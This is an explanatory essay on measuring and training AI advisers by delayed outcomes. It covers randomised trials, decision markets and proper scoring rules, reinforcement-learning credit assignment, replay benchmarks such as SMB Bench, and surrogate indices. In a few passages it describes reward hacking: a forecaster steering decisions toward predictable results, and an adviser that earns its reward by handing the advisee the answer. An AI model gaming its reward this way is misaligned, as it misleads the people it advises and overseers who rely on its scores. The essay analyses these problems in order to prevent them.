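Two trials in Kenya measured outcomes that depended less on how people felt. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 640 small-business owners a GPT-4 assistant that answered questions over WhatsApp. The others received business guides, which such owners seldom use. Because both groups got some help, any difference between them was less likely to come from simply taking part. The researchers surveyed the owners about revenue and profit four times over two months, and 97% completed all four surveys.

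On average the assistant had no detectable effect (0.05 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.16). But the researchers had decided in advance to compare owners whose businesses had been doing well with those whose businesses had not. According to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the weaker businesses did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, and the stronger ones may have done over 15% better. Otis and colleagues found stronger evidence for the loss than for the gain, with *p*-values of 0.02 and 0.09 after correcting for testing several effects at once.

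The two kinds of owner asked similar questions and received similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. The assistant offered three to five suggestions per question. Owners of weaker businesses tended to pick generic ones, such as cutting prices and spending more on advertising. Owners of stronger businesses found more specific ideas, such as a new car-wash detergent that customers wanted or a way to get power during blackouts. An adviser that offers a list leaves the advisee to choose from it, which is the hardest part of the decision. A developer who rewarded such lists by average profit would conclude that they make no difference, even though they may be helping some people and harming others.

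The second trial tested advice to clinicians. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), studied 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics. They randomly gave 52 of 103 clinicians a tool that used GPT-4o to read their notes during a consultation and warn them of possible mistakes. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower in the group with the tool. The interval around that estimate ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

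Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the consultations were more likely to approve of the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the notes when the clinician had the tool. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) had earlier studied an almost identical tool over 39,849 visits in the same network, and physicians' ratings favoured it there too. The ratings may be right, since the trial's results are consistent with up to 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients. But a developer who had only the ratings would be much more confident in the tool than the patients' outcomes justify.

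Among 1,000 of the most serious warnings, a panel rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 19.5% and partly followed another 57.3%. Better outcomes may therefore depend as much on getting clinicians to act on the warnings as on improving the model. Hospital admissions and deaths were too rare to compare. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest effect on them could take more than 100,000 patients.

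The longest follow-up in these three trials of AI advice was the business trial's two months, against nine years in the GAIN data.

### Forecasts that depend on the decision

An office might try to avoid running trials by asking good forecasters what would happen under each option. A prediction market such as Polymarket turns people's bets on an event into a probability. A decision market has a separate set of bets for each option and cancels the bets on options that aren't chosen. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) credits the term "decision market" to the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson has also proposed futarchy, a form of government in which voters choose the goals and markets are used to select the policies expected to achieve them best.

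Critics of futarchy object that these prices can be confounded in the same way as an employment office's records. Suppose a training scheme has no effect, and a ministry will adopt it only if unpublished figures show that the economy is growing. If 70% of job seekers find work in a growing economy and 60% in a shrinking one, the market should predict 70% employment with the scheme and 60% without it. The ten-point gap comes entirely from what the decision reveals about the economy.

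Defenders reply that the gap disappears if traders know everything the ministry knows, perhaps because officials can trade too, or if market prices alone determine the decision. Critics answer that people must bet before they know the final prices. If the scheme will go ahead only when later trading reveals good news about it, an early bet on employment under the scheme will be settled only if the news is good, so the early price will be too high. Defenders also propose deciding some cases by lottery and settling only the bets on those cases. This solves the problem because a lottery reveals nothing about the economy. But the ministry must then be willing to let chance decide a real public policy, and the market becomes a way to forecast the result of a randomised trial.

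Even a single expert with no hidden information may have a reason to lie. Take one of the weak candidates from the earlier example, with a 40% chance of steady work after the course and 30% after taking the job instead. The office asks the expert for both probabilities, chooses the option with the higher one, and later gives the expert a Brier score, where lower is better. An honest forecast of probability *q* has an average Brier score of *q*(1 − *q*). If the expert answers honestly, the office chooses the course and the expert's average score is 0.24. If the expert falsely puts the course at 20%, the office chooses the job, the average score improves to 0.21, and the false forecast is never checked because the candidate doesn't take the course.

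If a model uses its own forecasts to choose between options and is rewarded for their accuracy, training could teach it to recommend options with predictable results over options with good ones. The Brier score is proper for forecasts of events that the forecaster can't influence, but here the forecast affects which event the office observes. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) gives the stricter condition needed here, which is that no false report may earn a better average score than the truth, even after allowing for the report's effect on the decision.

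Chen, Kash, Ruberry and Shnayder proved in 2011 that meeting this condition strictly requires every option to keep some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts. The office must also divide the score by that chance. If it chooses option *i* with probability *φᵢ* and the forecast for that option would score *Sᵢ*, the expert's average score is

Σ *φᵢ* × (*Sᵢ* / *φᵢ*) = Σ *Sᵢ*

The probabilities cancel, so the expert can't gain by steering the decision. In the example, honest forecasts now score 0.24 + 0.21 = 0.45 on average. The false forecast of 20% for the course scores 0.28 on that option, which worsens the total to 0.49. The same weights correct for uneven advice, so a lottery can both keep the forecaster honest and let us measure the effect of the advice. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) uses this kind of scoring to train software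 agents that make repeated choices.

Randomising means the office sometimes chooses an option it expects to be worse. If it does so 5% of the time and the option lowers a person's chance of steady work by 10 percentage points, the average loss is half a point. A smaller probability reduces the loss but makes the scores erratic, because an option chosen once in a thousand cases has its score multiplied by a thousand. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) mentions the alternative of asking one expert for a recommendation and designing the payment around the decision-maker's interests. Similarly, a developer can reward the model for the outcome instead of the accuracy of its forecast. This removes the incentive to recommend options that fail predictably, but the model still has to try each option sometimes to learn which is best. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in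 Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring forecasts of a proxy that can be observed whichever option the office chooses. The office can then always choose the option that looks best, but only if the proxy is good.

### Limits of randomised advice

**Consent.** An adviser misleads people if it presents a random choice as its considered judgement. The office could instead explain that both options seem suitable and that it is testing which one to suggest. Fewer people might then follow the suggestion. If the suggestion's effect on uptake fell from 25 percentage points to 10, the office would need about six times as many people to detect the same effect of the course. Researchers can often stop a trial early if one option is clearly doing better, but an office that waits nine years for outcomes may have advised everyone before the first results arrive.

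**Dropout.** A lottery makes the groups comparable at the start, but the people who answer a survey years later may no longer be comparable. Suppose 95% of each group responds, the same overall retention as in the UK trial, and the office finds 62% in work among the remaining people advised to take the course and 60% among the others. Depending on what happened to the missing people, the true effect of the advice could be anywhere from −3 to +7 percentage points, so even retention this high can't rule out bias that would hide or reverse such a small effect.

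**Few units.** A ministry can't give each citizen a different tax system, so it may have to randomise whole regions. If three of six regions adopt a change, there are only 20 ways to choose those three. Even if the change had no effect, the adopting regions would have the three best results one time in 20. Grouping also reduces the information in a larger trial. In the Kenyan trial, each clinician saw about 91 patients. If even 1% of the variation in outcomes came from differences between clinicians, the roughly 9,300 patients in the analysis would provide only as much information as about 4,900 independent ones.

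**People who were not advised.** Some of the people who find work after a course may take jobs that others would have had. Suppose that 610 out of 1,000 people in each group would be in work without any advice, and that advising one group merely transfers ten jobs to it from the other. The office would then see 620 advised people in work and 600 unadvised, and would credit the advice with a gain of 2 percentage points although it had created no jobs. Advice that spreads between people causes the opposite error. Agweyu and colleagues note that clinicians with the tool worked alongside clinicians without it and may have passed on what they learned, which would make the tool look less useful than it was. To detect either problem, researchers can randomly vary the share of people they advise in each town and compare unadvised people across towns. The trial then randomises towns rather than individuals,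 so the office needs many more towns than it is likely to have.

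## Dividing the result among many decisions and causes

A careers adviser that works with someone for nine years may make dozens of recommendations, from taking a course to moving city, but the earnings record gives only a single total at the end. To train on that total, a developer has to work out which recommendations mattered and how much of the result came from events outside the adviser's control, such as a recession. Both tasks are part of credit assignment, which *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, 2023) describes as learning an action's influence over an outcome from a finite amount of experience.

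*Skill or Luck?* (2024) treats the world's randomness as the moves of an imaginary second agent and splits the result between that agent and the real one. A lottery winner chose the winning numbers, but any other numbers had the same chance, so the whole prize counts as luck. When we judge one recommendation, the adviser's other recommendations also act as noise, since poor advice in the third year can make good advice in the first look bad.

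Each independent cause of the outcome adds noise, which increases the number of cases needed under the earlier sample-size formula, *n* ≈ 15.7 *σ*²/*δ*². Suppose a recommendation improves the outcome by 0.2, and one independent cause adds noise with a variance of 1. The developer needs 15.7 × 1/0.2², or about 390, cases per arm. With twenty such causes, the variances add up to 20, and the developer needs about 7,850 cases per arm to detect the same effect.

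### Comparing the result with what was expected

The simplest training method credits every recommendation in a case with the final result. For a recommendation *a* in situation *x*, it moves the model by an amount proportional to

*G* × ∇ log *π*(*a* | *x*)

where *G* is the result, *π*(*a* | *x*) is the probability that the model makes the recommendation, and ∇ log *π* is the direction of change that makes it more likely. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the problem with a football match. Alice plays badly, but her team-mate Megan is excellent and they win, so training makes everything Alice did more likely. Over enough matches her mistakes would lose more games than they won, but that could take a very large number of matches.

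Developers can reduce the noise by subtracting a baseline *b*(*x*), usually the result they would expect in that situation:

(*G* − *b*(*x*)) × ∇ log *π*(*a* | *x*)

Suppose job seekers with recent experience earn $300,000 on average over nine years and those without it earn $200,000. After receiving advice, one experienced person earns $290,000 and one inexperienced person earns $215,000. If advice is credited with total earnings, the advice to the experienced person gets more credit. Subtracting each group's average as a baseline gives that advice −$10,000 and the other advice +$15,000. The subtraction causes no bias as long as the baseline doesn't depend on which recommendation the model made. The probabilities of all possible recommendations sum to one, so raising one lowers others, and the baseline's effects on them average to zero.

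A poor baseline can still add noise. GRPO, the algorithm the forecasters used, takes the average result of several attempts at the same task as the single baseline for the whole case. *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the extra variance grows with the square of the baseline's error. Suppose half of all attempts succeed, but an early mistake cuts the chance to 10%. The right baseline for decisions after the mistake is then about 0.1. A baseline of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.16, compared with only 0.01 for no baseline (*b* = 0). In a search task, Jiang and colleagues found that this mismatch could worsen as the number of turns grew. A baseline fixed on a job seeker's first day could become outdated over the following nine years.

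### Predicting the result along the way

Instead of one baseline, a developer can fit a model *V*(*x*), called a critic, that predicts the final result from any situation along the way. Temporal-difference learning credits each step with the change in this prediction:

*δ* = *r* + *γV*(*x*′) − *V*(*x*)

Here *x*′ is the next situation, *r* is any reward that arrived during the step, and *γ* discounts later rewards. Suppose the result is steady work after nine years, with no discounting. The predicted chance of steady work rises from 55% to 65% when someone finishes the course, stays there when they change jobs, and drops to 50% when a recession begins. The course gets +0.10 and the job change gets 0. The recession distorts the credit only for the advice given just before it, whereas crediting advice by the final result alone would spread the distortion over all nine years. Once the critic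 is accurate, the developer can also assign credit without waiting for the result.

The bias comes from errors in the critic. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) points out that a critic goes wrong when different situations look the same. Two people may both be in work after six months, one in a job with prospects and the other in a dead-end job. If the records don't show the difference, the critic gives both the same prediction, and the advice that led to the better job gets no extra credit. *RUDDER* (2018) describes a second problem, which arises when the reward comes only at the end. New information first reaches the step just before the reward, so the estimates for early steps can stay wrong for a long time.

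Developers can trade some bias for noise by adding up the changes over later steps:

credit at step *t* = *δₜ* + (*γλ*)*δₜ*₊₁ + (*γλ*)²*δₜ*₊₂ + …

With *λ* = 0, the credit depends on the next prediction. With *λ* = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, so the credit is the actual result minus the prediction at step *t*, and it includes all the noise in the result.

A critic that predicts results well can still assign credit badly. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, tested critics on language-model agents that did simulated household tasks and online shopping. The researchers returned to the same point in a task, tried several actions, and continued from each one several times to see which worked best. The critics' rankings of these actions were less accurate for decisions further from the end of the task, and close to chance for the earliest ones.

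*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) found a similar gap in a simulated forest fire fought by hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft. Four critics explained over 90% of the variation in the team's results. But the credit they gave to individual actions was 9 to 42 times as large as the true effect, which Moghaddasi measured by rerunning the fire with different actions. The critics also ranked the 20 possible actions almost identically for a hand crew and an aircraft. A critic can predict the damage mostly from the state of the fire, and it is never trained on results for the actions that nobody took at that moment. So a developer who checks only how well a critic predicts earnings learns little about whether it credits the right advice.

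### Using what became known later

After nine years, the developer knows more than the adviser did at the start, and can use some of that knowledge to set the baseline. Suppose there was an even chance of a recession, and people like a particular job seeker earn $300,000 without one and $240,000 with one. The ordinary baseline is the average, $270,000. If there was a recession and the job seeker took the course and earned $250,000, the course is credited with −$20,000. If the baseline takes the recession into account, it is $240,000, and the course is credited with +$10,000.

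*Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* (Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) used such baselines to subtract the effects of outside events in computer networks, queues and simulated robots, and got more stable training and better final results. In the twenty-cause example, subtracting the effects of fifteen causes would cut the requirement from 7,850 cases per arm to about 1,960, and subtracting those of nineteen would bring it back to 390.

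Mesnard and colleagues proved that such a baseline introduces no bias if the later information is independent of the action, given what the agent knew when it acted. If this condition fails, the baseline can hide the action's effect. Suppose the course raises earnings by helping people become nurses, and the baseline includes whether someone became a nurse. The developer would then compare nurses with nurses, and the course would get no credit. A national recession clearly meets the condition, but an illness or a divorce may not, since losing a job can contribute to either. Mesnard and colleagues have the system learn which later information to use, with the constraint that it not reveal which action the agent took.

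Harutyunyan and colleagues start from the result and ask how likely it is, given that result, that the agent had taken a particular action. Suppose the office recommends the course at random to half of a group of similar job seekers, and everyone follows the advice. Of those who take the course 65% end up in steady work, compared with 55% of the others. Among people in steady work, the share who took the course is therefore 0.65/(0.65 + 0.55), or 54.2%. If *h* is this share and *π* is the original probability of 50%, the credit for a success after the course is

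1 − *π*/*h* = 1 − 0.5/0.542 = 0.077

and a failure gets zero. Averaged over everyone who took the course, the credit is 0.65 × 0.077 = 0.05, which is right, since the course group did 5 points better than the overall 60%. An ordinary baseline gives +0.40 for a success and −0.60 for a failure. That also averages 0.05, but with far more noise.

The developer still has to estimate *h*, and small errors matter. An estimate of 50% would give the course no credit, and 46% would make it look harmful. Hindsight methods help most when a model can estimate *h* from many related cases, but any error in that model biases the credit.

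### Replaying the same moment

In a simulator, developers can restore an earlier moment, change one decision, and keep every later random event the same. If *ξ* stands for those events, the credit for choosing *a* over *a*′ is

*R*(*a*; *ξ*) − *R*(*a*′; *ξ*)

The difference between two independent runs, each with twenty causes of unit variance, would have a variance of 40. If the same twenty causes affect both runs equally, the variance is zero, and the difference between a single pair of runs is exactly the effect of 0.2.

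Moghaddasi found that using different random events in the two runs made the variance of the credit 934 times larger. It also made 47% of the credit values negative, even though fighting the fire can never increase the immediate damage in this simulator. Agents trained on credit from one-step replays let the fire do less damage (an average score of 20.9%) than agents trained on a shared team reward (26.6%). Agents trained on a critic's credit did no better than those trained on the shared reward, scoring 27.0%.

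Replay requires the whole situation, and a transcript of the conversation may omit part of it. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which it's impossible to tell from the transcripts even whether an action helps or harms. To apply it to the job seekers, suppose half of them have a trait that the transcripts omit. Everyone with the trait takes the course, everyone else takes the job, and all of them succeed. In one case, those with the trait would have failed in the job, and the others would have succeeded either way. The success rate would then be 50 points higher if everyone took the course than if everyone took the job. In another case, those without the trait would have failed on the course, and the others would have succeeded either way, so the rate would be 50 points lower if everyone took the course. The transcripts are identical in both cases.

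Keeping random events the same across two runs is also difficult. Simulators usually draw random numbers from a single sequence. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) explains that if a changed decision causes one extra event, every later event may get a different number, and proposes tying each number to a specific event. Even then, the two runs can diverge over long periods. When Moghaddasi replayed actions to the end of the fire, even 256 replays per action were too few to rank the actions reliably.

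Without a simulator, a developer can learn a model of the world and run replays in it, as *Look Back* (2026) does. This approach is unbiased only if the learned model is exact. The developer can also replay recorded outside events under different decisions. Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues did this at Amazon in *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (2026), using past demand, prices and delivery times to simulate new rules for ordering stock. They trained a model on the simulations to forecast how much stock would arrive each week, then checked it against two real deployments. Compared with a model trained on real records from older ordering rules, its forecast error was 1 to 3 percentage points lower in one deployment and 12 to 19 points lower in the other.

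This method assumes that decisions don't affect the recorded events. It would mislead a shop whose customers order less after a late delivery, because the replay would use the same demand however badly the shop served them. An employment office could replay a recession, but it has no record of how an employer would have responded to an application that nobody sent.

### Ninety days at a wholesaler

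*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) describes SMB Bench, a simulator in which decisions can hurt a business weeks later. A language model buys fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler over 90 days. Each morning it starts a fresh conversation with only its own notes, searches the business records, compares suppliers and places orders. If shelves are empty, the records don't show how much customers would have bought. If a restaurant receives too little, it quietly orders less in later weeks. The model can set a rule to cover shortages from a local market, which protects customers but costs about two and a half times the wholesale price and uses up cash.

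Bansal and colleagues tested 16 models in 859 valid runs across six businesses, each with three versions that look identical on the first day. Customers ignore shortages in one version and react to them in the other two, and in one of those two the cheapest supplier also becomes unreliable from day 21. Only three models made more profit on average than a fixed buying rule that follows a simple formula and keeps no notes. A scripted expert made $10,795, more than any of the models.

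| Buyer | Average profit, all versions | Customers ignore shortages | Customers react to shortages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 | $10,145 | $6,551 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 | $9,346 | $6,881 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 | $12,545 | $4,640 |
| Fixed buying rule | $6,412 | $10,051 | $4,592 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $907 | $9,401 | −$3,340 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −$3,036 | $7,745 | −$8,426 |
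| GPT-6 Luna | −$8,667 | −$117 | −$12,942 |

Claude Opus 5.5 nearly matched the rule when customers ignored shortages but lost money when they reacted. To see whether models noticed the cause, Bansal and colleagues examined 323 runs by nine models in which customers reacted. The model wrote that customers were ordering less because of its own earlier shortfalls in 21.4% of the runs. It also extended protection to all six regular customers within three days of writing this in only 3.7% of the runs. Grok 4.7 noted the connection in 26 runs but never acted on it within three days. These figures probably understate the models' performance somewhat, because some had protected most customers early on and had less to correct.

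In one run, Gemini 4 Argon solved the problem by comparing customers. It had protected two of them on day 2. By day 10, their orders had held up while those of the other four had roughly halved, so it protected the other four that morning. A careers adviser with a single client can't make this kind of comparison.

### Training on replayed mornings

Bansal and colleagues then used replay to train Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model. They took recorded runs by leading models, restored each to a morning between days 60 and 85, and had Qwen continue from there four times. All four continuations faced the same random events as the original run. A continuation earned a reward of 1 if it finished the 90 days with more profit than the original run, and 0 otherwise.

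They had also tried rewarding profit in dollars, but a run that crashed counted as a loss of $65,000. If one continuation crashed and three others each lost $20,000, the crash lowered the average so much that the three poor runs looked like great successes. On the same starting mornings, the share of continuations that finished fell to 69% with the dollar reward, compared with 94% with the one-bit reward. The two training methods also differed in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

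After only four updates, the trained model lost an average of $4,495 per quarter on a business it had never seen, compared with $5,984 for the untrained model under the same instructions. The improvement of $1,489 had a standard error of $1,133, so the 95% interval runs from about $700 worse to about $3,700 better. Consistency improved more clearly. The trained model switched off customer protection once per quarter on average, compared with 5.8 times before training, and lost more than $10,000 in one quarter out of twelve instead of three. It was hardly any better at recognising that sales understate demand when shelves are empty (85.6% against 84.7%).

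Protecting customers was also expensive, because the model relied on emergency purchases even when cheaper wholesale stock was available. It had practised only the last 5 to 30 days of a quarter, so its training included no direct reward or penalty for decisions in the first two months.

In an earlier attempt, Bansal and colleagues scored each decision separately, rewarding the model for how well it restocked onions each morning, as measured by the expected margin on that item. Its scores rose, but profit over the full 90 days fell. Onions shared delivery charges, storage space and cash with everything else, and early versions of the model ordered so aggressively that the warehouse turned away up to 306 cases in a quarter. The fall in profit showed that the researchers could not solve the credit problem by judging onion orders in isolation, as they had assumed.

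### Advisers for software agents

Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, trained an AI adviser on whether its advisee, another language model, succeeded at a task. They stopped the advisee partway through, had the adviser write 16 different pieces of advice, and let the advisee continue from that point separately with each one. Each piece of advice scored 1 if the advisee succeeded and 0 if it failed, and the researchers turned the 16 scores into credit as in the usual form of GRPO. Only the adviser learned from this, and nobody rated the advice. Both models were versions of the small Qwen3-4B. The table shows how often the advisee succeeded with different advisers.

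| Adviser | Multi-step questions, sources supplied | Multi-step questions, Wikipedia search | Simulated household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 10.4% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3-4B without this training | 23.3% | 16.1% | 20.2% |
| Kimi K3, a more capable model, without this training | 29.1% | 19.2% | 30.2% |
| Qwen3-4B trained on outcomes | 46.9% | 21.1% | 49.7% |

The small trained adviser clearly beat the more capable untrained one on two of the three tasks, and the gap on the third could be due to chance. It also helped some models it had not trained with. Different advisees seemed to need different advice. On a web research task, the small advisee benefited most from suggestions to search further, while a larger one benefited most from being told to stop searching and answer. This comparison is only suggestive, because the advisees chose when to ask for help.

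Polezhaev and colleagues warn that when a task has no further steps, the adviser can maximise its reward by solving the problem itself and giving the advisee the answer to copy. Rewarding the adviser for the advisee's success does not by itself encourage advice that leaves the decision to the advisee.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to training an adviser purely on whether its advice worked. It was possible because the researchers could return the advisee to the same moment sixteen times. An employment office could give sixteen pieces of advice to sixteen similar people, but they would differ in ways their files don't record, and each would have different luck. The office could also simulate job seekers with a language model, but the simulated careers would reflect what people have written about careers, including the mistaken beliefs that training on outcomes was supposed to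 correct.

### Randomising more than once

The nearest substitute in medicine is a sequential multiple assignment randomised trial, or SMART. *The Comprehensive Adaptive Multisite Prevention of University Student Suicide Trial* explains that researchers can randomise the same participant several times, depending on how the person responds to earlier treatment. For example, *Adaptive dietary and exercise strategies for weight loss in Adults with Prediabetes* describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned people to one of two diets. After four weeks, they randomly assigned those who had not responded to one of two kinds of individual counselling. They could then compare four strategies, each combining a diet with a kind of counselling for people who didn't respond to it.

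An employment office could do the same. Suppose it randomly assigns 400 job seekers to the course and 400 to a job. A year later, 200 of the people who took the course are in steady work, and the office gives them no further help. It randomly assigns 100 of the other 200 to personal coaching and 100 to a second course. After nine years, 160 of the 200 early successes are in work, along with 50 of those who had coaching and 30 of those who took a second course.

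To evaluate "course, then coaching if needed", the office can't simply combine the 200 early successes with the 100 people who had coaching. That would give 210 out of 300, or 70%, but only half of the people who needed more help received coaching. The early successes had a one-in-two chance of following this strategy and the coached group a one-in-four chance, so the office gives them weights of 2 and 4:

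(2 × 160 + 4 × 50) / (2 × 200 + 4 × 100) = 65%

The same calculation gives 55% for "course, then a second course". Because both steps were assigned at random, the office can also measure the effect of each one. It could find that the course looks worse than the job after a year but makes later coaching more effective, which a trial of the first decision alone would not show.

These trials are still much smaller and shorter than careers advice would require. *A review of use of external data and update on reporting standards* found that 92.5% of them randomised people at two stages. The median completed trial had 360 participants, and the median follow-up was 12 months. If half of 360 people respond to the first treatment, only about 45 non-responders will receive each combination of first and second treatments. Even short treatments can take years to test. The two-stage trial in *Interventions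 for methamphetamine use among people on methadone maintenance treatment in Vietnam* had a 12-week first stage but took nearly three years from the first enrolment to the last data collection.

Twenty choices between two options make more than a million possible sequences, too many to test each one. The office could instead randomise each choice separately and use the same people to estimate the average effect of each one. If each effect is 0.2 and the total variance is 20, about 15,700 people would be enough. This would show which recommendations help on average, but it could miss those that help only in combination.

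The office must also decide early who counts as a success, because that determines who is randomised again. The final comparison still uses the nine-year outcome, but extra help can go to the wrong people if the early measure is poor. Employment at six months would be a poor measure because it is biased against the course.

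## Predicting late results from early measurements

Employment at six months makes the training course look bad because it leaves out whatever people gained by studying. An office can instead take several early measurements and use old records to work out how much each matters for the late result. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a general method that combines two sets of data. The first comes from a short experiment in which the office randomly assigns people to the course or the job and follows them for only a year or two. The second consists of past cases with both early measurements and final outcomes. The office doesn't need to know what advice those past job seekers received.

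On the past cases, the office fits a model

*μ*(*S*, *X*) = E[*Y* | *S*, *X*]

which gives the average outcome *Y* among people with early measurements *S* and starting characteristics *X*. This prediction is the surrogate index. The office then calculates the index for everyone in the experiment and compares the two arms:

estimated effect = average *μ*(*S*, *X*) in the course arm − average *μ*(*S*, *X*) in the job arm

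Suppose 30% of past job seekers who had neither work nor a trade certificate after 18 months were in steady work after nine years. Having work at 18 months adds 30 percentage points to that figure, and having a certificate adds 20. The office now runs an 18-month experiment.

| | Course arm | Job arm | Difference | Weight from past cases | Contribution to the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In work at 18 months | 60% | 80% | −20 points | 0.3 | −6 points |
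| Holds a certificate at 18 months | 85% | 5% | +80 points | 0.2 | +16 points |
| Predicted steady work after nine years | 65% | 55% | | | +10 points |

The job leads by 20 points on early employment alone, but the course leads by 10 on the index. Counsellors don't have to judge how much a certificate is worth compared with a job, because the weights come from past cases, but they still have to decide what to measure.

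### Three assumptions

In the formulas below, *A* is the arm a person is in, ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and the variables after the bar are held fixed.

The experiment must assign people at random, or at least in a way that depends only on recorded characteristics:

*A* ⊥ (*Y*(0), *Y*(1), *S*(0), *S*(1)) | *X*

Here *Y*(1) and *Y*(0) are a person's potential outcomes with the course and with the job, and *S*(1) and *S*(0) are the matching early measurements. Assigning people to the course or the job by coin toss guarantees this condition.

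The next assumption, surrogacy, is that the arm tells us nothing more about the outcome once we know the early measurements:

*A* ⊥ *Y* | *S*, *X* (in the experiment)

Surrogacy fails if the course helps people in a way that nobody measured, such as by introducing them to a classmate who offers them a job in the fifth year. More measurements make surrogacy more plausible because they capture more of the ways the course can help. A partial failure causes only a limited error in the estimated effect. If people with the same measurements and characteristics differ between the arms by at most 3 percentage points in their chance of steady work, the estimate is wrong by at most 3 percentage points.

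Finally, comparability requires that the same early results lead to the same late results in both sets of data. If *P* records whether a person comes from the experiment or from the past cases, then

*P* ⊥ *Y* | *S*, *X*

This fails if employers no longer value the certificate as they once did. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) describes a less obvious failure. If past certificate holders often went on to further training, the index counts the benefits of that training as benefits of the certificate, and so overstates the effect of a new course with no further training after it. The paper proposes estimating the effects of the later training from the historical data and adjusting the index for them.

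The office can't test surrogacy and comparability with these two datasets, because neither contains both the arm and the outcome for the same person.

### Nine years of GAIN from six quarters

Athey and colleagues had nine years of data on GAIN, the Californian welfare-to-work scheme, so they could compare the index's predictions with what happened. They used Riverside as the short experiment, with 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 controls, and set aside its later outcomes. As past cases they used 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring whether each person had been in the programme or the control group. The early measurements were employment, earnings and receipt of aid in each quarter. The main outcome was the share of the 36 quarters in which a person worked. The Riverside programme raised this share by 6.4 percentage points.

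| Early quarters used | Effect predicted by the index | Average effect over those quarters alone | Effect that the early measurements fail to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 points | 4.9 points | 5.2 points |
| 3 | 4.2 | 10.4 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 6.1 | 11.7 | 0.4 |
| 12 | 6.5 | 10.8 | −0.4 |
| 24 | 6.4 | 8.5 | −0.5 |

Six quarters of data were enough for the index to come close to the true effect. Assuming that the early effect would last would have given an estimate of 11.7 points, nearly twice the true effect, because Riverside's advantage shrank over the years. The index also predicted earnings well, estimating a gain of $239 a quarter when the true gain was $249. Its standard error for employment was 35% smaller than that of the direct nine-year estimate, a reduction that would otherwise require a trial more than twice as large.

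The greater precision can be misleading, however. With one quarter of data, the index would have given an estimate of 1.1 points with a standard error of 0.3, and the 95% interval would have ended far below the true effect of 6.4. Predictions vary less from person to person than real outcomes do, so their averages look precise whether or not they capture the effect. An index that predicted the same outcome for everybody would show an effect of zero with a standard error of zero.

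Athey and colleagues checked surrogacy by testing whether the arm still predicted the real nine-year outcomes in Riverside after accounting for the early measurements. Most of the effect was unexplained with one quarter of measurements, and almost none was with six (last column of the table). The check for comparability was less favourable. People in Riverside worked about 1.1 points less over the nine years than people elsewhere with the same six-quarter record, a gap too large to attribute to chance. The gap did little harm to the estimate, probably because a gap that is similar for everyone lowers both arms' predictions equally and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

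Two features of this test made it easier than the task an employment office would face. First, the 36-quarter average includes the first six quarters, so about 2 of the 6.4 points were already known. For the other 30 quarters, the predicted average effect works out to 5.0 points and the true one to 5.3, which is still a good result. Second, the GAIN experiments all began in the late 1980s, so the people at all four sites went through much the same economy. An office today would have to learn its index from people who looked for work at least nine years ago.

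The estimate also depends heavily on the assumptions. Without the surrogacy assumption, the six-quarter data are consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points, and without the comparability assumption, with any from −7.6 to +19.4. No one could have known in advance that six quarters would be enough, because checking this requires the nine-year outcome. Athey and colleagues suggest that researchers build a shared library of indices that have matched real late outcomes, so that the next job-training trial can start from one that has worked before.

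### Development trials and online platforms

Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, repeated this kind of test on nine long-running randomised trials in development economics. However they fitted the index, it tended to underestimate positive long-term effects, by an average of 0.05 standard deviations. They suggest this happened because the trials had not measured everything through which the treatments worked, and because the prediction models were biased. The bias seemed smaller for simpler treatments. It did not depend on how accurately the index predicted individual outcomes, so a developer can't use predictive accuracy to show that an index is safe to use.

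For the job seekers described earlier, whose yearly earnings have a standard deviation of $20,000, a bias of 0.05 standard deviations comes to $1,000 a year, as much as the whole effect of the course. But the index's standard errors were on average only 52% as large as those of the real long-term estimates. If both figures applied to the job seekers, the index would typically be closer to the truth than the real nine-year outcome in any trial with fewer than about 580 people per arm. In larger trials the real outcome would be better, because adding people reduces noise but not bias.

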